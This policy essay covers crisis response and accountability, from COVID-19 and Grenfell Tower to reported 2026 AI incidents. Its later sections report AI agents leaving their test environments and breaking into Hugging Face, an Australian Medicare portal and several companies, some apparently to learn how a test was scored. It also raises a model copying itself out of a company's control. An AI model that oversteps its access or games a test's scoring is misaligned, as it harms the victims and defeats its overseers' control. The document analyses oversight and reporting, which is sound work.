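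Governments have funded some defensive technology. The US defense research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes in a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use. But public support can disappear quickly. In April 2025, the American contract to maintain the CVE list, which defenders worldwide use to identify software flaws, came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. That August, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although some of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines had used mRNA.

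Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and local institutions to work together, which the American government does badly. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is easier, and the burden falls mainly on those companies. They say resilience needs polycentric governance, so their explanation is also a criticism of the approach they prefer.

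AI companies and their foundations now supply much of the newer money for defensive technology. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would split the money. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits pay for finding flaws, and the donations can pay people to fix them. Because the credits could be worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software may receive reports faster than they can write fixes.

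## What did COVID-19 show about central and dispersed crisis response?

When defenses aren't ready in time, governments have to manage the emergency itself. COVID-19 is the best-documented recent case of nearly every government doing so at once, and people cite it both for and against centralization. They often conflate how much authority the World Health Organization (WHO) should have over countries, how much a national government should have over its own states or regions, and who should perform particular functions, such as designing a test, running drug trials or buying vaccines. The answers to these questions can differ. The United States, for example, is a federation, but it began the pandemic with a single authorized test.

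### One test and one trial

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, designed that test itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it on February 4, 2020, and the CDC sent kits to state and local laboratories. Within days, many of the laboratories reported that the kits gave false signals on samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later blamed contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

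Many university and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but under the emergency rules they needed the FDA's authorization before using them on patients. The FDA relaxed this requirement only on February 29. A few days earlier, researchers on the Seattle Flu Study had begun testing their stored nasal swabs without permission and found the virus in a local teenager who had not recently traveled. South Korea approved its first commercial test on the same day that the FDA authorized the CDC's, soon approved others, and had tested tens of thousands of people by the end of February.

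Any laboratory can produce a faulty kit, but this one delayed testing across the country because the rules kept substitutes out. Dropping the rules also caused problems. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without prior review, but many were inaccurate, and in May it tightened the policy again.

Britain's RECOVERY trial is the best argument for central coordination. Researchers at Oxford University started it in March 2020 to test several possible treatments under one simple protocol, and the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enroll patients. By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. There were 2,104 patients on the drug and 4,321 on usual care, so the standard error of the 2.8-point difference was about

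√(0.229 × 0.771/2,104 + 0.257 × 0.743/4,321) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. With 100 patients in each group, it would have been about 6 points, and nobody could have told a benefit of this size from chance.

Most researchers elsewhere worked on a smaller scale. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 Therapeutic Clinical Trials*, judged that only about 5% of the trial arms they examined were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. One exception was the Solidarity trial, coordinated by the WHO. By autumn 2020 it had enrolled more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries and found that four repurposed drugs did little or nothing. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so the WHO needed no power over governments to run the trial.

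RECOVERY and the CDC's test were both central projects, but a mistake in RECOVERY would have done less damage because other researchers were free to run their own trials and could have contradicted its results.

### Buying ventilators and vaccines

In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another and the federal government for masks and ventilators. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, complained that the bidding had raised the price of a ventilator from $25,000 to $45,000. Higher prices can attract new production, but factories couldn't expand much within weeks, so the states mostly paid more for the same machines.

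The European Union's governments avoided a similar contest over vaccines by letting the European Commission negotiate for all 27 countries. Each country could buy doses in proportion to its population, which protected small states such as Malta. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that the EU had eventually secured enough doses but had started buying later than Britain and the United States. By the end of March 2021, nearly half of Britons had received a first dose, compared with roughly one in eight EU residents. Joint buying doesn't explain the whole gap, since Britain also authorized vaccines earlier and delayed second doses to stretch its supply. By the end of 2021, about 80% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated.

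The American government also bought vaccines centrally, so the contrast is in how the buying was done rather than in constitutional structure. A single buyer helps most when supply is fixed and rival bids would only raise the price. But when the goods don't exist yet, a single buyer's delay affects everyone it buys for.

### Federal and unitary governments

Under Swiss law, the federal government can take over from the cantons in an "extraordinary situation", and it did so from March to June 2020. In the autumn the cantons were largely in charge again. Many were slow to close businesses as infections climbed, and by late October Switzerland had one of the highest infection rates in Europe. There was a similar delay in England, where the central government made the decision. On September 21 its scientific advisers recommended considering a short lockdown, but the prime minister imposed one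 only in November, for the whole of England.

Germany's chancellor and state leaders met often to negotiate common rules. *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis* (Kuhn and Morlino, 2021) compared Germany with Italy, which is less decentralized, from March to August 2020. It found less legal and political conflict in Germany and attributed this to the country's coordinating institutions and political culture. It did not measure lives saved. German cooperation later weakened. In March 2021 the leaders agreed to restore restrictions wherever infections passed a set level. The agreement failed when several states did not apply it consistently, and in April parliament used its higher authority to replace it by writing the threshold into federal law.

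Death rates don't separate federations from unitary states. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates how deaths in 40 industrialized countries differed, over 52 weeks before mass vaccination, from what they would have been without the pandemic:

| Deaths compared with expectation | Federal states | Unitary states |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6% lower | Australia | New Zealand, Iceland |
| 15–20% higher | Switzerland, Belgium | England and Wales, Portugal, Bulgaria |
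| At least 20% higher | United States | Poland, Czechia, Slovakia |

The three countries in the top row are islands that could control who arrived, which probably mattered more than their constitutions did. Results varied widely between federations. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* reports about 158 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Belgium by December 2020 and about 4 in Australia. Results also varied widely under a single constitution. Life expectancy in 2021 was 1.58 years below its expected level in the German state of Thuringia but only 0.13 years below in Schleswig-Holstein, according to *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality*.

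### Do any studies isolate the effect of structure?

Statistical studies with larger samples disagree about whether regional authority improved or worsened outcomes. Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared 80 countries and found that those with more regional authority recorded more cases and deaths per person in 2020. However, *Institutions and the uneven geography of the first wave* found that European regions with more autonomy had fewer excess deaths.

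The studies may disagree partly because of what they counted. Shafi and Mallinson used officially reported cases and deaths, which depend on how much a country tests and how it defines a COVID-19 death. Corrao, Rea and Blangiardo (2021), in *Lessons from COVID-19 mortality data across countries*, found that Belgium had the highest reported death rate of eleven Western countries but not the highest excess mortality, possibly because it used the broadest definition. Belgium is a federation, so a broad definition there makes federalism look worse. Shafi and Mallinson also controlled only for population density and the share of people over 65, not for wealth or trust.

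Two of the regional study's results are the reverse of what one would expect. It links better regional government to more deaths, and populations with more people over 65 to fewer deaths. The virus may have reached some rich, well-run regions first.

A third study, *Decentralisation, unfunded mandates, and the regional response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, covers 445 regions in 26 countries during 2020 and 2021. It finds that excess mortality was higher where regions had "unfunded mandates", meaning more responsibilities than money to carry them out. Once the analysis includes this mismatch, political and fiscal decentralization no longer have a significant link with deaths. The measure is

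*U* = *P* − *F*,

where *P* is a region's political authority and *F* is its spending per person, each standardized so that they are comparable. Because *U* is built from the other two, the result has a narrower meaning than it first appears to. Regions with more authority and more money in step did neither better nor worse, while regions with more authority and no extra money did worse. That is useful evidence about funding. It also fits the simpler explanation that regions with more to spend had fewer deaths, although the study controls for income.

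Other differences between countries could easily hide an effect of structure or be mistaken for one. In a sample of 35 countries up to mid-November 2020, *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* found that trust in government, taken alone, accounted for about 22% of the variation in deaths, while income per person and the share of people over 65 accounted for about 1% each. However, *Public health factors help explain cross country heterogeneity in excess death* finds that age, existing illness and trust in hospitals all matter. State capacity matters too, since the 445-region study found markedly lower excess mortality where the national government was more effective. The link with trust also changed over time in Germany, where *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that states with more trusting populations had fewer excess deaths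 in the first year but larger increases afterward.

None of these studies shows an effect of structure itself. There are only about 25 federations in the world, their constitutions were not randomly assigned, and they differ from other countries in size, wealth and many other respects. The evidence therefore does not prove that federalism was deadly or resilient during COVID-19. The cases of individual functions are more informative because we can see how each success or failure came about.

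### An alarm that governments ignored

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, on January 30, 2020. In *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), an independent panel that reviewed the response at the request of the WHO's members concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency by January 22. The panel partly blamed the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which it thought made the WHO too cautious and too dependent on governments' consent.

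That delay was about eight days. The panel was at least as critical of February, which it called a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing hospitals and tracing infections. Many acted only after the WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, almost six weeks after the formal alarm. A faster alarm would have helped, but no rule obliged governments to do much in response.

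The panel wanted the WHO to be able to investigate outbreaks at short notice and publish its findings without a government's approval. It also wanted a new treaty. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one, and WHO members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

The agreement does not yet bind any country. Its members had postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*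 reported after talks in July that richer countries wanted anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries could not then tell which company had used their data, so they could not claim the vaccines.

Members missed their May 2026 target for completing the annex. A ninth round of talks ended on November 13 with progress but no finished text, and negotiators will meet three more times between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). By then, almost five and a half years will have passed since governments agreed to negotiate, and the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, may not take part. Governments amended the existing regulations faster, approving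 changes in 2024 that took effect for most countries in September 2025. The changes include a new "pandemic emergency" level of alarm.

### How much time would AI leave?

Dispersed responses to COVID-19 had time to improve by imitation. Officials could compare death counts across countries and copy those with fewer deaths. But this took months, even though the threat was visible. In the 445-region study, neither decentralization nor unfunded mandates had a detectable link with deaths in the first half of 2020, when governments everywhere were improvising. Better-funded regions did better only in the second half.

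Software can spread much faster than a virus that passes from person to person. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It disrupted more than a third of England's hospital trusts. No hospital had time to learn from another's response, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet address that the ransomware checked. He needed nobody's permission, which is somewhat reassuring about dispersed defense, but he was lucky that the attackers had left such an easy way to stop it.

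Geography helped against the virus but may not help against AI. New Zealand could close its border to travelers, but a country can't keep out an open-weight model. During the pandemic, officials could also use deaths as a common, if imperfect, measure of failure. With AI, companies and governments may disagree for weeks about whether a system caused a blackout or is still running somewhere.

An AI failure can be slow. A model that gives slightly bad medical advice might do its damage over years, leaving plenty of time to compare responses to the problem. A fast failure is better compared to COVID-19 in February 2020, when what a country could do depended largely on the testing capacity and legal powers it already had.

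### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules for AI are close to impossible while the United States and China compete, and that a serious crisis may be what makes them possible. They argue that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules when four conditions hold:

- leaders describe the event as a shared problem;
- somebody has the legitimate authority to decide quickly;
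- institutions for coordination already exist;
- the important players' interests are aligned.

The response to the 2007–08 financial crisis is the main example of success. Central banks and finance ministries already existed, the major economies were all in trouble, and experts understood how the panic was spreading. Governments then raised banks' capital requirements and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators, though poorer countries had little say in the rules. After the WannaCry attack, Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 is a warning because governments blamed one another for the outbreak, competed for vaccines, and relied on a weak WHO, even though the need for cooperation was obvious.

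They recommend drafting agreements in advance that governments could adopt quickly, giving AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, preparing ways to shut models down, and opening private channels between rival governments. Most of this would be useful even if no crisis led to a treaty.

Their recommendations are easier to support than their theory. With three main cases and four conditions, the theory can explain almost any outcome, which makes it hard to test. COVID-19 harmed every major power, which should have encouraged cooperation, but their explanation for why it didn't relies on features that became clear only afterward. They also judge a response largely by whether new rules followed rather than by whether it limited the harm. Like the Ostroms' trial and error, their approach depends on a failure that people survive, but the failure must also be serious enough to change politics.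 The AI incidents of 2026 have not yet produced binding international rules.

### Agreeing on responses beforehand

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and mostly neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. For example, the policies don't cover a case in which a model copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

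Companies are tempted to free ride on one another's preparations because pausing a product or keeping staff on standby is expensive. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a disaster only if their combined contributions were large enough. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

He proposes adapting three devices from other fields. *Precommitment* binds people to act in advance, as the International Health Regulations do by obliging governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. *Shared protocols* let people interpret a warning without arguing over its meaning, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for classifying nuclear incidents does. *Standing venues* bring the same people together before they need one another's help, as American agencies do with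 the owners of power grids and other infrastructure.

A Scenario Response Registry would combine central and dispersed response. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For a scenario in which a stolen model attacks hospitals, a cloud provider might plan to suspend every account running suspicious code, while security researchers plan to test repairs on that provider's machines. Each plan is sensible on its own, but the suspensions would lock out the researchers. The authority could find this conflict in the filings before an attack, and the two organizations wouldn't have to agree on how likely the attack is.

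The registry suits polycentric governance because everyone keeps their own authority and adjusts to what the others intend. Its likely weakness, judging by COVID-19, is that governments may not act on the information they receive. The health regulations that Mengesha takes as a model produced an alarm, but most governments failed to act on it. The United States and Britain, which the Global Health Security Index rated the world's two best-prepared countries in October 2019, then had far more deaths than many countries ranked below them.

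Mengesha anticipates part of this problem. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they didn't act when their own trigger was met, and governments could favor those with better plans when awarding contracts. A bond has to be large to work. If suspending a model for a week would cost a developer $300 million, a $50 million bond gives it little reason to comply, and it may deny that the trigger was met. Someone independent would have to decide within hours whether it was. Mengesha would also hold regular drills and use the results to update the scenarios. The drills could at least show beforehand whether the person with the authority to suspend the model can be reached.

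## Who notices and who answers when responsibility is shared?

Drills can show who would act in an emergency, but they don't settle who has to answer for what happened. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a frank report about its own mistake meets only part of this definition, because the report's readers can't make the company answer questions or face consequences.

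Sharing responsibility makes it harder to establish who should notice a problem and who should answer for it. Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The person at the top often knew little about it, and blaming everyone treats the official who objected the same as the one who caused the harm. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and what they could have known. His later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), puts more weight on the people who design and oversee organizations, who can be at fault for leaving a gap even when everybody below them followed the rules.

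Thompson wrote mainly about governments, which have someone at the top. Julia Black's *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008) examines the harder case, in which several bodies regulate the same activity. Each body depends on the support of different groups, whose demands conflict. For example, a certifier that satisfies consumer groups by being strict may lose the manufacturers who pay it. Because no single body controls the outcome, nobody can account for the whole, even though each body can give a reasonable account of its own part.

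### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the walls in aluminum panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, traces how the panels came to be installed even though many people along the way could have prevented it.

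The manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that the panels performed very badly when folded into the "cassette" shape later used at Grenfell. It did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, whose certificate did not distinguish between the shapes. Panels of this type also burned violently in a test the government commissioned in 2001, but officials neither published the result nor tightened the official guidance.

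The people working on the tower then relied on one another. Studio E, the architect, relied on the cladding subcontractor, Harley, for specialist knowledge. Harley thought that others on the project, and ultimately the local council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe. Rydon, the main contractor, relied on its subcontractors and consultants. Exova, the fire engineer, wrote in a draft strategy that the changes would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building, and said it would confirm this in a later version. Exova never wrote that version, nobody insisted on it, and the council's inspectors approved the work without it.

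The inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials had thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. Council inspectors also faced the conflicting demands Black describes. They competed with private inspectors for work, so they had to enforce the law against builders they wanted as customers.

More checkers might have made little difference, because the existing ones were not independent. The certifier relied on the manufacturer's data, the designers relied on the certificate, and each company on the project relied on the others. The inquiry could compel witnesses and pass judgment, but it could not punish anyone. When it reported, more than seven years after the fire, prosecutors had not charged anyone with causing the deaths.

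### The July breach of Hugging Face

Three sets of AI incidents in 2026 show how quickly institutions notice a failure and who answers for it. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face. *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (ARY News, 2026), which carries a Reuters summary, reports that OpenAI's agents began trying to leave their test environment around July 9 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it.

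On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI found signs of trouble in its own systems. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

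OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs well before July. Görgen cites a New York Times report that employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. The managers answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach to a regulator, because California's law mostly requires reports only when there is actual harm. Hugging Face supplied much of the early public information. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Hugging Face published a detailed account in late July, while OpenAI offered only a short list of points.

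OpenAI then investigated itself with outside help. OpenAI (2026) says its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, the security company CrowdStrike checked its account of what the agents did, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behavior. OpenAI and the two groups published their reports on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, as Görgen notes, but by early December no authority had announced a penalty.

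### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case involved far less damage and a much longer silence. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program. Most of what followed is known from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turns them into a timeline:

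- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing past test and training runs.
- At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public.
- At 2:12 p.m. on September 11, the agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On September 15, after a weekend, they confirmed that the flaw existed.
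- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have said something sooner. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email. On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models. Its six examples did not include the Australian case, possibly because OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

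On September 23, in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach. He blamed OpenAI for the delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Nobody had been required to notify anyone. In October OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting was currently at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's government had chosen that arrangement. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators, and gave the new AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported.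 A few months before the plan, a study drawing on 64 experts had warned that sector regulators could manage AI in medical devices or aircraft, but that "no one is in charge" of the broader risks of general-purpose models, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

The criminal side of the case looks like Grenfell on a smaller scale. A government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offense, but the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Head Topics, the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions, so the difficulty is probably in applying offenses written for people to an act that no person intended.

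### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular is a contractor that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In several of its tests in the spring, a setup error gave models access to the real internet, and they got into the systems of real companies. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July and later confirmed that the breaches OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed were all part of the same issue.

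The public heard about the incidents one company at a time, starting with Anthropic in late July. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta followed on August 5. Two days later, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular published its own account on August 14 without giving a total.

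Google confirmed its three cases only in September, after journalists had found out about them. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, reports that Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but had seen no need to tell the public because its model did no damage. The developers and Irregular investigated themselves, and no sanction has followed.

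Google's reasoning would be acceptable if the cases were unrelated. But as Constantin points out, four developers losing control of four models suggests a problem with the models, while one badly configured test suggests a problem with a supplier. Officials need to know which it is before choosing a remedy. For weeks only Irregular could see all the cases together, and it had commercial reasons to say little about its clients.

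| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 9 | June 18, US time | April and May |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by August 12 | Irregular and Anthropic, in July |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by OpenAI | September 23 | Late July to September 18 |
| Duty to report to a regulator | Probably none | None | None that the companies acknowledged |
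| Main investigators | OpenAI with outside groups; Hugging Face | OpenAI; government taskforce | Irregular and its clients |
| Official sanction by early December | None announced | None | None announced |

### How the incidents measure up to Bovens's definition

The Medicare case came closest to full accountability. Parliament acted as a forum. OpenAI answered questions there, and a senator obtained the government's correspondence. But parliament had no rule to enforce, so the third part of the definition, consequences, was missing. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned a good deal, but the forum supervising the review was a committee of OpenAI's own board.

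An assessment written before these incidents had predicted much of this. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judged six arrangements for governing AI by six criteria from political theory. Besides accountability, these include legitimacy, whether outsiders can correct or halt the system, and whether the arrangement can survive the failure of one part. Each arrangement got one of four grades on each criterion, from "strong" to "failing":

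| Arrangement | Accountability | Power to correct or halt | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Strong | Strained |
| Nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Sentencing software in US state courts | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
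| AI developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost gave voluntary commitments the lowest grade for accountability because developers choose what to disclose, answer to no outside forum and face no penalty. The July breach fits the points about outside forums and penalties better than the point about disclosure, because Hugging Face published what it knew without waiting for OpenAI.

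Sentencing software, which estimates whether a defendant will offend again, illustrates a tradeoff in polycentric governance. States choose their own tools, so one bad tool can't compromise the whole country, and Rost grades resilience as adequate. But because each state chooses separately, nobody monitors the tools across states or collects reports of their errors, which makes mistakes harder to notice.

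The grades are the judgments of one person, who also designed the framework, and six cases are too few to establish causes. Rost also acknowledges that voluntary commitments may fail because they are voluntary, regardless of how capable the models are. That explanation is more hopeful, because a legislature can make the commitments mandatory.

### What overlap catches

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who wanted to remove it as waste. He argued that agencies with overlapping duties can protect the public, just as spare systems keep a single fault from bringing down an airliner, provided that one agency can fail without disabling the others.

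Several events of 2026 support him, because organizations found or investigated problems without a central authority telling them to look. Hugging Face caught what OpenAI had missed, and Transluce found the intrusions into US government websites. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. METR and Redwood completed their reports within about six weeks of the July attack, a small fraction of the time the Grenfell inquiry took.

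But overlap can also make each checker less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan called this "social shirking" and warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security if each guard relied on the others. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 20% of dangerous faults. A second inspector, equally careful and independent, would reduce the share that both miss to

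0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If each relaxes because the other is there, and misses half of the faults, they together miss

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%,

which is worse than one careful inspector. Two inspectors do better than one only if each misses fewer than about 45%. At Grenfell, several organizations put in almost no effort on the question of whether the panels would burn.

Checkers seem less likely to shirk when they have their own reasons to look. Hugging Face was defending its own computers, and Transluce's researchers build their reputations by finding what a developer has missed. Shirking is a greater danger when a checker can satisfy its duty by pointing to someone else's certificate. But even motivated victims are an unreliable safeguard, because Services Australia and at least two of the companies that Claude entered noticed nothing.

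### A named lead authority

The Grenfell inquiry thought responsibility for construction was too fragmented and recommended a single regulator answering to a single minister. The British government accepted most of this in 2025, but refused to let the regulator test and certify products because that would create a conflict of interest. This division is sensible for AI too. One authority can be responsible for making sure somebody has examined a danger, while other people do the examining and can contradict the authority.

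A lead authority needs more than a title. It has to receive reports directly and have the power to demand more information. Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator, who learned of the Medicare breach nine days after Services Australia received the email. The agency had told another national body, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, four days before the coordinator found out, according to Tom's Hardware. A lead authority also has to be reachable outside office hours, since the agents at Hugging Face finished their attack in a weekend.

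### Mandatory incident reporting

The Medicare dates make it possible to estimate what a reporting law would have changed. Suppose OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, and had discovered it on August 12:

| Stage | Actual days | Days with a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 55 | 55 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 29 | 3 |
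| The National Cyber Security Coordinator learns of it | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 93 | 67 |

Sending the report straight to the coordinator would also remove most of the last nine days, for a total of about 58 days. Nearly all the remaining delay is time spent on detection, which a reporting deadline doesn't shorten. A developer could also file fewer reports by searching its records less thoroughly. A reporting law therefore also needs a duty to monitor models during tests and internal use, which OpenAI's employees had reportedly asked for.

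The Irregular case also suggests that contractors should have to report as well as developers, since a contractor may be the only one who sees a pattern, and that reports should go to one register in each country, in a format that other countries' officials can read. With such a register, an official would have had four similar reports within days of Irregular's calls in late July. The public did not learn of the fourth until about seven weeks later.

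Companies report more willingly if doing so doesn't count against them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations. Australia plans something similar, and companies that make timely reports can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. It is less clear whether reporting will be mandatory. Albanese described mandatory reporting as decided, but the recommendation his government accepted was only to "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

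### Investigators on the model of air-accident boards

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress separated it from the transportation department in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department's regulators. The board can compel evidence, and manufacturers help establish the facts but do not write the conclusions. Claimants can't use the board's report as evidence in a damages suit. Its recommendations are not binding, though the regulator must respond to them publicly. In Bovens's terms, the board supplies information and judgment and leaves consequences to others. People can speak more openly to an investigator who doesn't punish them, but another body then needs the power to do so.

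The 2026 investigations fell short of this model in different ways. METR and Redwood were independent of OpenAI but needed its cooperation. Australia's rapid review had government backing, but Bot Mutiny lists Services Australia, the agency that missed both the breach and the email, among the bodies that conducted it. The government released 18 recommendations but withheld the findings behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations address what went wrong. Australia had an alternative in the Cyber Incident Review Board, which its new cybersecurity law provides for. The government was already drafting the board's membership rules in early 2025, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*.

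In 2022 the United States created a board of this kind for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which combined officials with industry experts. It had no power to compel evidence, but in 2024 it still produced a severe report on how Microsoft's mistakes had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The executive can abolish an investigative board that it created, which is a good argument for creating one by statute.

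An AI board would also have a harder job than an air-accident board. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and the law requires the aircraft to carry recorders. The evidence of an AI incident is mainly logs that the developer owns and may delete, so the board would need a rule requiring developers to keep them for a fixed period. It would also need staff who could interpret the logs, and most such people work for developers.

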